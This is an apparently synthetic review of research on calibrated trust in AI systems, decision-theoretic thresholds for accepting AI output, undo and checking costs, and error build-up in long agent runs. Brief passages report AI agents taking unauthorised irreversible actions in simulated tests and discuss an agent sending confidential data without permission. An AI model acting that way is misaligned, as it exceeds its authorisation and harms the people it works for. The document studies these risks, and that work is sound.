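# Calibrated trust in AI systems, and whether recoverable errors make coarse trust enough

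## What calibrated trust is, and the claim that recoverable errors need less of it

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Researchers have treated it as a goal for decades, first for autopilots and factory controllers and now for chatbots and coding assistants. People who trust a system too much accept its mistakes, and people who trust it too little reject its good work. So the usual advice is to learn as accurately as possible where a system does well and where it fails. Some researchers who design user interfaces think people do not always need that much accuracy. If a person can see an AI system's mistakes and undo them, a rough idea of its reliability may be enough.

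Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to tighten a report in a word processor that keeps every earlier version. She also asks it to answer a customer, and it writes the email and sends it at once. On both tasks, the assistant makes a mistake that matters one time in twenty. If it mangles a paragraph of the report, she can restore the earlier text in a few seconds. If it promises the customer a refund that the company does not give, the customer may read the promise before she does. Her expectation of the assistant may be the same in both cases, and equally accurate, but misplaced trust harms her far more with the email.

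### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that an AI system will do a given task well. Reliance is the person's behaviour, such as accepting an output or letting the system act. Lee and See (2004) make this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review that AI researchers still use. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off, because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical papers.

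Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Lee and See use the older words misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

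In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) discuss over-reliance on language models, the systems behind chatbots. They also count it as over-reliance when someone gives the model a decision it should not have been given. They add that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. That makes over-reliance harder to identify than it was on the Royal Majesty, where the ship was either on course or not.

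### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with too much trust above it and too little below. Resolution is how finely trust tracks real differences in reliability between tasks or cases. When resolution is poor, large differences in the system's capability hardly change how much a person trusts it.

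Specificity concerns what exactly a person trusts. Functional specificity is high when someone trusts each function of a system separately, and low when they trust or distrust the system as a whole. Temporal specificity describes whether trust follows changes in the system from moment to moment or only its long-run record. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies all three terms to AI tools for programmers.

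An invented example shows how calibration differs from resolution. Suppose an AI assistant gets spelling right 99% of the time, writes a sound summary 85% of the time, and recalls statistics correctly 56% of the time. A user who gives it these tasks equally often expects it to be right about 80% of the time, whatever the task. Her trust matches its average accuracy, but is 24 points too high for statistics and 19 points too low for spelling. This is coarse trust, meaning trust of low resolution. Low functional specificity tends to produce it, because a person who trusts the system as a whole doesn't distinguish the tasks it does well from those it does badly.

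If asked how much she trusts the assistant, this user would answer "80%" and appear perfectly calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), where XAI stands for explainable AI, similarly criticises many experiments for still measuring trust with one overall self-report, although good reliance depends on recognising when a system is reliable and when it is not.

Trust can also go out of date when a system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes errors on elderly patients.

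AI researchers also use the term model calibration, which means how well an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that if a model is 80% confident across many decisions, roughly 80% of them should be correct. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), language models answering chemistry and materials science questions were somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 83%.

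Trust calibration is about the person's expectation, which can be well or badly calibrated regardless of how well calibrated the system's confidence is. A user can ignore accurate confidence figures, while a user who knows that a system overstates its certainty can discount its figures and trust it about as much as it deserves. People seem to start by taking the figures at face value. Participants in an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026) began by believing that higher AI confidence signals higher accuracy.

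### Mental models and error boundaries

To know when to trust an AI system, a person needs a mental model of it, meaning working beliefs about what it does well and badly. The error boundary is the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the error boundary and the user's mental model. The error boundary is a function f that takes an input x and the AI's output h(x), and returns true if the output is the correct action and false otherwise. The mental model is a function m that returns true for the inputs on which the user trusts the AI. The mental model uses the features that the user can see, which need not be the ones the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication, a fact that is missing from the hospital's records.

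Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation (m is true and f is false), and under-reliance is overriding a right one (m is false and f is true). With the coarsest possible trust, m gives the same answer for every input. That may work well enough most of the time with a very accurate system, but Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance, because a user who accepts everything is only complying.

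Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on how people learn such boundaries. For each input, the AI recommends an action, the person decides, and a reward or penalty follows. An accurate mental model matters a great deal in this setting because the person cannot reverse a decision.

### The claim about recoverable errors

Citing Bansal and colleagues, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld accept in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) that users typically need an accurate mental model of where to trust an AI system. But they make an exception for AI-resilient interfaces, which help users notice, judge and recover from AI choices that are wrong for them. They argue that "a less precise sense of trust is needed" with these interfaces because users can more easily identify unwelcome choices and recover from them. A "choice" is anything the system decides for the user, such as which details a summary leaves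 out or which word a translation uses.

Glassman and colleagues state the argument very briefly, but one can fill in the steps. A mental model of the error boundary lets the user guess, before looking closely, whether this is the sort of case that the AI gets wrong. If the interface shows what the AI did, with enough context to judge the result, the user can inspect the case and has less need to guess. If the user can also reverse a bad choice that they missed at first, a wrong guess does little harm. Errors in the user's trust then do less damage, so the trust can be rougher.

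This fits Lee and See's account, in which trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical and matters only where a person is vulnerable. An interface of the kind Glassman and colleagues describe would make observation practical again and leave the user less vulnerable.

The claim also has some appeal because, for many tasks, nobody could draw the error boundary in advance. Glassman and colleagues stress that writing, searching and summarising often have no best answer. A suggested sentence can be true and well written but still not what the writer wants to say, and only the writer can tell. Even with a very detailed record of the system's accuracy, she could not predict which suggestions she would dislike.

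### Noticing, judging and recovering

The argument holds only if errors are recoverable, meaning that the user can notice them, judge them to be wrong and reverse them without unacceptable effort or harm. If the user can't do all three, they still need accurate trust.

Glassman and colleagues illustrate noticing with a spam filter. When the filter lets spam into the inbox, the user sees it and deletes it. But when it puts a real message into the spam folder, the user does not know the message exists unless she looks there. Once found, the two mistakes are about equally easy to reverse, since moving a message out of the spam folder takes no more effort than moving one in. However, the user may find the lost message weeks late or never.

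Glassman and Kummerfeld's mail accounts forward messages to a single inbox, except those labelled as spam. After enough embarrassment over finding mail they hadn't answered, they began checking their spam folders regularly. This habit is a form of fine-grained trust. Because the interface hid one kind of error, they still had to learn where the filter makes mistakes.

People also miss choices that are not hidden. Someone whose attention is elsewhere can overlook a small change in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. People may not recognize a choice as one if the system always makes it the same way. And they often notice a choice but decline to think about it, as most do with new terms and conditions. AI coding tools are a good test because, in principle, they do nearly everything right. The programmer sees the suggested code, can judge it against the surrounding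 program, and is free to refuse it. Glassman and colleagues warn that the programmer may still accept plausible but buggy code at a glance.

To judge an AI's answer, a user needs enough context to form a well-informed opinion of her own. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* gives the example of a Google search Glassman made for the chance of having twins at different ages. An AI-written answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women in several age brackets over 35. A second automatic answer further down gave the same numbers, which looked like confirmation, but both answers came from a single web page. When she opened that page, she found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproductive technology, where transferring several embryos at once is not uncommon. The rate for women under 35, which both answers had left out, was even higher.

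The quoted numbers were accurate but addressed to a different question from hers, and she couldn't have known that from the results page. She had better luck with a search on folate in pregnancy. Two answers differed by a factor of ten, a gap large enough that she opened the sources and found that the higher dose was for higher-risk pregnancies.

Whether an error is recoverable also depends on the user's ability to judge it, even when the interface is the same. An experienced speaker of both languages may catch a subtle slip in a machine translation, while someone who knows only one of them will struggle to catch any mistake.

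Designers have given most of their attention to recovery. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Two of these are to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. Glassman and colleagues agree with both but object that a user has to notice an error before she can correct it.

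The list supports them. None of the 18 guidelines explicitly recommends helping users notice a particular mistake. One recommends helping users understand how often the system may make mistakes, but a frequency is coarse information because it does not show which outputs are wrong. Amershi and colleagues illustrate easy correction with a voice assistant that displays the reminder it has just set, with a prompt to edit it. The display happens to make a wrong reminder visible, but a product could satisfy the wording of the guideline without such a display.

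Version history lets the office worker restore the report, but it does not help her notice errors. If the assistant drops a qualification from page nine and the word processor does not mark the change, the old wording is safe in the history, but she has no reason to look for it. With the email, she may spot and understand the mistake within a minute and still be unable to take back what the customer has read. She can send a correction, which will probably be enough for a wrong meeting time but probably not for a confidential price list.

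### What the claim rests on

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* is a working draft from May 2024, and its passage on trust is three sentences long. Glassman and colleagues argue from worked examples and audits of common types of software. They believe one interface meets their full specification, a reading tool from the same group that greys less important words but keeps them legible. They do not measure how precise users' trust is or compare users with fine and coarse trust on the same task, so their claim about trust is plausible but untested.

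Later work from the group extends the idea but doesn't test that part of it. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed prototypes to 22 legal professionals and interviewed them about their work. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that judges who consult language models need something better than a chat window, which gives a single answer and hides how much the answers vary.

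Glassman and colleagues concede that, in their approach, the extra context people need for noticing and judging often slows them down, and that past some point people may stop using the system.

Glassman and colleagues also expect that these interfaces may make it easier for users to refine their trust over time, because users can see when the AI's choices fit their preferences and goals and when they do not. If so, people would start with coarse trust and make it more precise as they saw mistakes. That is possible, but easy recovery could also make trust harder to refine, because a person who can undo anything has less reason to remember where the mistakes were. A person who has come to trust a system may also look less closely and so see fewer of its mistakes. Glassman and colleagues themselves note that a summary may tempt people to read the original less carefully. Trust would then still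 matter even when errors are easy to undo, because it affects how carefully the user looks. Glassman and colleagues also do not say how much less precise trust can safely be, which must depend at least on how often errors go unnoticed and how much harm each one does.

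## Theory: how precise trust must be at a given cost of error

A person deciding whether to use an AI system's output needs to know only whether the system is reliable enough, not exactly how reliable it is. How reliable is enough depends on how much harm an error would do and how much work the output would save her. Decision theory expresses this as a threshold, the probability of being right above which accepting the output is the better choice. It also gives a way to calculate how much she would lose by choosing wrongly, and from that, how precise her trust has to be.

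### The acceptance rule

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives such a threshold as part of a project on training AI systems to suit their users. In its model, the system recommends a decision, and the user either accepts it unchanged or ignores it and solves the task herself. The system is right with probability p, and the user is right with probability a when she solves the task. A correct result is worth 1 to her and an incorrect one is worth −β. Solving the task subtracts λ for her time and effort, while accepting takes no effort.

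On average, accepting brings her p − (1 − p)β, and solving the task brings a − (1 − a)β − λ. Rearranged, these are (1 + β)p − β and (1 + β)a − β − λ. The −β appears in both and cancels, so accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the rule. She should accept when p is at least c, where

c = a − λ/(1 + β).

A wrong result leaves her 1 + β worse off than a right one, because she misses the gain of 1 and loses β. If doing the work herself takes no effort, she should accept the system's result only when the system is at least as accurate as she is. The more effort it saves her, the less accurate it has to be, but a larger β reduces this allowance. For a user who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. It rises to about 0.92 if β is 5, and drops to 0.55 if β is 1 and she is right only 80% of the time.

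The difference between the two payoffs is (1 + β)(p − c), so a wrong choice loses (1 + β)|p − c|. With a threshold of 0.75 and β = 1, accepting a system that is right 70% of the time loses 2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per task, which is a fifth of the time and effort she would lose by doing the task herself. Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure of reliance also includes losses from choosing badly.

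Bansal and colleagues' model also implies how precise trust must be, though they do not address the question. Suppose the user's estimate of p is off by at most δ. She chooses wrongly only if the threshold lies between her estimate and the true value. The true value is then within δ of the threshold, so she loses at most (1 + β)δ per task on average. To be sure of losing no more than 0.05 per task, she must know p to within 5 percentage points if β is 0, 0.5 points if β is 9, and 0.05 points if β is 99.

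Nobody learns a system's success rate to within 0.05 percentage points from everyday use. If the rate is near 99.5%, estimating it that closely with 95% confidence would require checking about 76,000 outputs. Estimating it to within 5 points would require fewer than 400. So if an interface really does make errors easy to recover from, Glassman and colleagues are right that trust can be much rougher.

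### Counting the errors that users catch

The user in this model cannot undo anything. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, extends the rule to allow undo and assumes for simplicity that the user's own work is always right (a = 1).

Suppose she notices an error that she has accepted with probability q, and reversing it costs her r. With probability 1 − q she misses it and pays the full β. The effective cost of an error is the average of the two:

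effective cost = qr + (1 − q)β.

This replaces β in the rule. In one example, a serious error has β = 99, doing the task by hand costs λ = 0.5, and pressing the undo button costs nothing.

| Share of errors she notices (q) | Effective cost of an error | Threshold for accepting (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 0.990 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 0.954 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.749 |

Being able to undo errors barely lowers the threshold until she catches nearly all of them. Catching half hardly changes it, because each error she misses still costs 99, so the average cost per error stays high. Raising the share she catches from 90% to 99% lowers the threshold five times as much as raising it from 0% to 90%, because it removes nine-tenths of the remaining misses.

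The office worker's assistant was right 95% of the time. At these stakes she should accept its work only if she catches at least 91% of its errors. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, she would have to catch 98.5%.

Noticing errors is not enough either if they are hard to reverse. If she notices every error but correcting each one has a cost of 9, the effective cost is 9 and the threshold is 0.95, about the same as if she could easily undo the errors she noticed but missed one in ten.

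Even if undo is perfect and free, the threshold stays at 0.5 in this version, because reversing an error still leaves the task not done. If she can then do the task herself, she recovers 1 − λ. If she also notices every error, the threshold falls to zero, because she loses nothing by letting the AI try first. But at q = 0.9, being able to redo the task only lowers the threshold from 0.954 to 0.952, because most of the expected loss still comes from the errors she misses.

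### The price of checking

People seldom notice errors for free. They have to read the summary against the original or run the code. Let v be the cost of checking, which the user pays on every output, right or wrong. Accepting with a check is better than doing the task when p is at least

c = 1 − (λ − v)/(1 + effective cost).

The AI now saves her only λ − v. If she catches 99% of errors and checking costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.80 rather than 0.75. At a checking cost of 0.4, it is 0.95. When checking costs as much as doing the task, the threshold reaches 1, so the AI has to be perfect to break even. A participant quoted in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) had reached this point and would rather do the job herself than check every step the agent took.

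Checking is also wasted on a system that is nearly always right. With v at 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, the user should do the task herself if the AI's reliability is below 0.80, accept and check its work if reliability is between 0.80 and 0.999, and accept without checking if it is higher. Most real systems fall in the wide middle range. A user who plans to check everything in that range needs only a rough estimate of the system's reliability, provided her checks actually catch 99% of its errors.

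Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a fuller version of this choice. Their worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking it. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and when she catches one she redoes the task from scratch. They prove that her best choice is always to do the work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate with a specific amount of checking. Mixing these options is never better, so a tiny change in her ability to spot errors can switch her from one to another. A manager could therefore see workers suddenly stop checking even though nobody's beliefs or abilities had changed much.

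Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician's reading of 38 X-ray cases to demonstrate how it can be used with data, not to test the theory. Checking the AI's diagnoses took about 62% as long as diagnosing from scratch, and they estimate that it caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

The quality of the check matters most when the stakes are highest. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act) that is about to ship a parcel to an address it has stored for a customer. It should ship routine documents without checking the address, but confirm the address before shipping something valuable. Above some value, it should decline the shipment without running the check, because a check that can be wrong would not make shipping safe enough.

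Suppose the address has a 5% chance of being out of date and the check is right 90% of the time. If the check confirms the address, a 0.6% chance of error remains. If declining to ship costs 0.5, declining is still better than shipping whenever a wrong delivery would cost more than about 86. Above that threshold, the check cannot change the decision, so it is not worth running. Wang and colleagues built a gate that chooses checks in this way. In a simulated environment, it cut the cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy, and neither policy let a harmful action through.

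### When a rough average is good enough

A second worked example compares coarse and precise trust. An AI system is 98% accurate on the easy 80% of a user's tasks and 60% accurate on the hard 20%, for an average of 90.4%. One user can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones, while another knows only the average and treats all tasks alike. Either user can do a task perfectly themselves at a cost of λ = 0.5.

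| Cost of an error (β) | Threshold (c) | User who knows only the average | User who can tell the tasks apart | Loss per task from coarse trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | accepts everything | accepts everything | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | accepts everything | redoes the hard tasks | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.95 | redoes everything | accepts the easy tasks | 0.24 |
| 99 | 0.995 | redoes everything | redoes everything | 0 |

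At β = 1, coarse trust leads to over-reliance. The user accepts the AI's work on hard tasks, a fifth of the total, when she should have done them herself, and loses 2 × (0.75 − 0.60) on each. At β = 9, it leads to under-reliance. She rejects good work on the easy tasks, the other four-fifths, and loses 10 × (0.98 − 0.95) on each. The loss peaks in between, at about 0.32 per task when β is 4.2, where the average equals the threshold.

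Coarse trust works as well as precise trust when β is below 0.25 or above 24. (Bansal and colleagues assume that β is at least 1, so the lower range falls outside their model.) The same holds whenever the threshold lies outside the range of the system's reliability across tasks, because the same choice is then right for every task. If errors are trivial, the user can accept everything, and if they are disastrous, she should redo everything, so knowing the AI's reliability more precisely would not help her.

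Bansal and colleagues found something similar with real data and a simulated user. On a set of credit-risk decisions, a model with 73% accuracy earned the human-AI team 0.487 per case, less than the 0.5 that a perfect human would earn alone. When they retrained the model to maximise the team's payoff, it became uncertain about every case, so every case went to the human. The model was too weak to help even though the stakes were low (β = 1).

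Now suppose that the cost of an error is 99 and the designer adds free undo. Without undo, the user is right to redo every task, so coarse trust loses her nothing. With undo, if she can catch 90% of errors, the effective cost of an error drops to 9.9 and accepting the easy tasks becomes better than redoing them. She benefits only if she can recognise those tasks. With precise trust she earns about 0.73 per task, but with coarse trust she still redoes everything and earns 0.50, a loss of 0.23. The loss falls to 0.06 if she catches 99% of errors, and disappears only if she catches at least 99.75%.

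This complicates the claim that trust can be less precise when errors are recoverable. When stakes are high, making errors partly recoverable can make precise trust more valuable. The claim holds once nearly every error is caught, or where errors did fairly little harm to begin with. The exact figures depend on two invented task types, and if the AI were about equally good at both, precision would matter over a narrower range.

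### Acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a similar threshold for when a system should act. His program LookOut read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked first, or did nothing, depending on that probability.

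Suppose that acting, compared with doing nothing, gains B if the user wants the action and loses C if she does not. By Horvitz's formula, the system should then act when the probability that she wants it is above C/(B + C). The acceptance rule has the same form. For a user who makes no mistakes, accepting a correct AI output gains λ over doing the task herself, and accepting a wrong one loses 1 + β − λ. Substituting these for B and C gives a threshold of 1 − λ/(1 + β).

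Horvitz notes that making an unwanted action less disruptive lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut can guess more often, for example, if the calendar opens in a spare corner of a large screen. He also recommends giving users a quick way to stop the service, and he prefers a system that does less but gets it right, since this spares users the work of undoing mistakes. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

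If a system can ask the user before acting, it needs two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. In an invented example, a wanted action gains 1 and an unwanted one loses 3. Asking first gains 0.8 if the user wants the action and loses 0.2 if she does not. The system should then wait when the probability that she wants the action is below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.93, and act above 0.93. If undo cuts the loss from an unwanted action from 3 to 0.3, the system should act from 0.33 upwards. Easy undo thus removes most of the reason for approval prompts, which ask the user to allow an action before it happens. The prompts are still worth the interruption when a mistake would be serious or irreversible.

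Horvitz dealt with uncertainty about what the user wants, whereas Bansal and colleagues deal with whether the answer is correct. LookOut could read the date correctly and still open a calendar the user did not want. Undo is a better remedy for that kind of mistake than for a wrong answer, because users usually know at once that they did not want something, but nothing alerts them to a wrong figure in a summary.

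Recent agents face the same choice with more options. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller to choose between asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. The controller weighs the chance of success against the cost of the interaction and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. To get training data, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted option, and let the agent continue. Unauthorised irreversible actions followed in 3% to 5% of cases whichever option came first, so a reversible first step did not guarantee that the rest of the run would be reversible.

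### When the user does not know the odds

These thresholds all assume that someone knows the probabilities. Bansal and colleagues model a user who takes the AI's stated confidence as its true chance of being right, but they warn that this can be dangerous in practice, because a confident system with a good record can still fail in unexpected ways when conditions change. If the AI's confidence is a poor guide, users may rely on their own mental model of the system instead, as when Tesla drivers learn to override Autopilot in sun glare or bad weather.

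The harm from misjudging an AI depends on the direction of the error. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much and more often fall below their employer's standard. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, which reduces the benefit they get from the AI but also protects them from its failures.

When errors can be undone, the user also needs to know how often she notices them. Suppose she thinks she catches 99% of errors that cost 99 each, but really catches 90%. She will use a threshold of 0.75 when the right one is 0.954. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she accepts its work and loses 0.59 per task, more than it would have cost her to do every task by hand. Her trust in the AI may be perfectly calibrated, but she overestimates how many of its errors she catches. This is hard to correct from experience because she can't count the errors she never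 notices. Experiments can estimate how often people typically notice errors, but her own rate may differ.

### Long tasks and errors that build up

The acceptance rule treats each task as a single bet, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. In that case, p has to be the chance that the whole run is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, if errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With a threshold of 0.95, a user could let it run for only five steps.

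Real errors are not independent, and the evidence conflicts on whether this makes long tasks more or less likely to succeed. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents carry out long chains of dependent software requests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single segments. Independent errors would imply about 35% success on chains of twenty segments, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than independence implies, and attributes this to clustered errors. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because if the error rate per step stays the same, clustering usually leaves more runs with no errors. An error rate that rises during the run, perhaps because one mistake leads to others, would explain the decline better.

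Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data behind both views cannot show which is right, because averages over many tasks mix changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks. Separating the two requires repeated runs of the same task. For a user, a good record on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about long ones.

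Zhou and colleagues adapt the decision theory to such runs. In their model, a wrong step makes every later step wrong until the user intervenes. At each checkpoint, the user checks the result so far. If it is wrong, she looks back for the first bad step and corrects it, and the agent redoes the rest. The model places checkpoints to minimize time. In one example with five steps, a user who has verified the first step should check again after the second, which is right only 70% of the time, and after the third. She can then let the last two, each right 85% of the time, run without a check between them.

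They tested the schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents. It cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Coarse trust is enough for the user here only because the software has a reliability estimate for every step. The model also assumes that she recognises an error whenever she checks, which some participants in the group's earlier pilot study failed to do.

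Small errors that are harmless one by one could also add up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 professional fields. They had 19 language models make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, so that a perfect model would return the original. After 20 such edits with no human checking, three of the best models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation. Newer models may well do better.

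About 80% of the damage came from rare failures in which a document lost at least 10 points out of 100 in a single round trip, rather than from many small slips. This makes the acceptance rule easier to apply, because it is easier to estimate the harm from one large error than from a hundred tiny ones. A large error should also be easier to notice if anyone looks. But early scores were misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after twenty GPT-5 had fallen to 48 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.

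Delay also raises the cost r of reversing an error. If an edit damages a report on Monday and the writer notices on Friday, restoring the earlier version also discards the week's good changes. So r grows with every edit made after the error, even though pressing undo is as easy as before.

### Harm to other people

β measures what an error costs the person who decides. Suppose that a wrong email costs an employee 1 and costs her employer and the customer another 8. She will accept any system that is right at least 75% of the time, but counting everyone's losses the threshold should be 95%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, her sensible choice costs the group 0.5 per email. Better calibration would not help, because she already knows exactly how reliable the system is.

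Huang and colleagues analyse this gap between workers and institutions. They find that a more capable AI can lower the quality of some people's work. People who are poor at checking are more tempted to stop doing the task themselves, and the errors they then let through harm the institution more than the worker. Rewarding visible checking reduces the problem in their model.

Including other people's losses in β would correct the threshold but still permit any action whose expected benefit is large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to agents that can stay silent, ask, assist or act. It weighs benefits against penalties for interrupting and for having to roll back mistakes, but holds that no benefit can make up for missing authorisation. For example, an assistant without permission to send out a confidential price list should not send it, even if sending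 it would probably help.

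## How calibration and over-reliance are measured

The acceptance rule depends on how reliable an AI system is and how many of its errors a person later catches. Researchers have many ways to measure what people expect of a system and whether they accept its advice. But they have only begun to measure how many errors people catch after accepting advice, and without that measurement nobody can test whether recoverable errors make coarse trust good enough.

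In most experiments, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer to it, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Suppose a clerk approves or rejects 200 expense claims in this way.

| Clerk's first answer | AI's answer | Claims | What the clerk does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100 | keeps his answer | 100 |
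| wrong | wrong | 20 | keeps his answer | 0 |
| wrong | right | 60 | switches to the AI's answer in 45 | 45 |
| right | wrong | 20 | keeps his own answer in 8 | 8 |

The clerk's first answers are right 60% of the time and the AI's 80%. His final answers are right 76.5% of the time (153 of 200). The AI has helped him, although he would have done better by always copying its answers. Whether he relies on it too much or too little depends on the measure.

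### Trust questionnaires

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy," on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the four statements were closely correlated, so the questionnaire was at least measuring something consistent.

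Answers to trust questionnaires only weakly predict behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they explained only about 18% of the variation in how much participants agreed with the AI's advice. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, attributes part of the gap between reported trust and behaviour to time pressure, which can make people follow advice they doubt.

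In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. One group also saw which words had most influenced the AI's answer. This group took up correct advice more often, but the two groups gave almost the same trust ratings (4.45 and 4.40), so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

It is also unclear what a well-calibrated rating would have been. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. They gave participants no accuracy figure. A rating of 4.4 out of 7 cannot be compared with 86% or 50%.

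### Confidence compared with accuracy

If people state their trust as a percentage, researchers can compare it with the system's accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions and a language model's answers, most of which came with an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the researchers calculated a calibration score and a resolution score.

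The calibration score is the expected calibration error. It sorts the ratings into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average rating in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − accuracy|,

where n is the number of ratings in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a person rates 60 answers at about 90%, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers at about 60%, of which 65% are right. Her error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points. The score does not show direction, and this person is overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others.

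Steyvers and colleagues measured resolution with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means the ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means they are no better than chance.

A person can do well on calibration error and badly on AUC. The user with coarse trust expected her assistant to be right 80% of the time at spelling, summaries and statistics alike, so her ratings all fall into one bin. The average accuracy in that bin is also 80%, so her calibration error is zero. Her AUC is 0.5, because all her ratings are tied and ties count as half. If a researcher grouped the same ratings by task, her calibration error would be 16 points. A low calibration error therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researcher grouped the cases.

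Steyvers and colleagues calculated the same scores for the model's confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. They call the differences between people's scores and the model's the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. These gaps show how much useful information about the model's reliability doesn't reach people. The discrimination gap was large, since people's AUC was about 0.6 with ordinary explanations and the models' was about 0.75 or higher.

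The calibration figures need more careful interpretation. To cover the model's full range of confidence, the researchers chose an unusually large share of questions on which it was unsure, and its accuracy on them was between 50% and 63%. Someone who knew how well the model does on ordinary questions would probably have looked overconfident on these. The choice of questions should matter less for AUC, which compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend directly on the number of each. Each participant also rated only 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so the researchers could calculate calibration error only for whole groups.

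Lee proposes a simpler measure of people's confidence in their own final decisions. It counts each decision as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and averages the distance between that number and the stated confidence. This does not work as a measure of calibration. A person who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, although her confidence matches her accuracy. Someone equally accurate who always claims to be certain gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.20.

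### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Measures of reliance are based on what people do. One of them, the agreement rate, is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The clerk's rate is 88.5% (177 of 200), but this overstates his reliance, because in 120 of those 177 cases he had already given the same answer himself.

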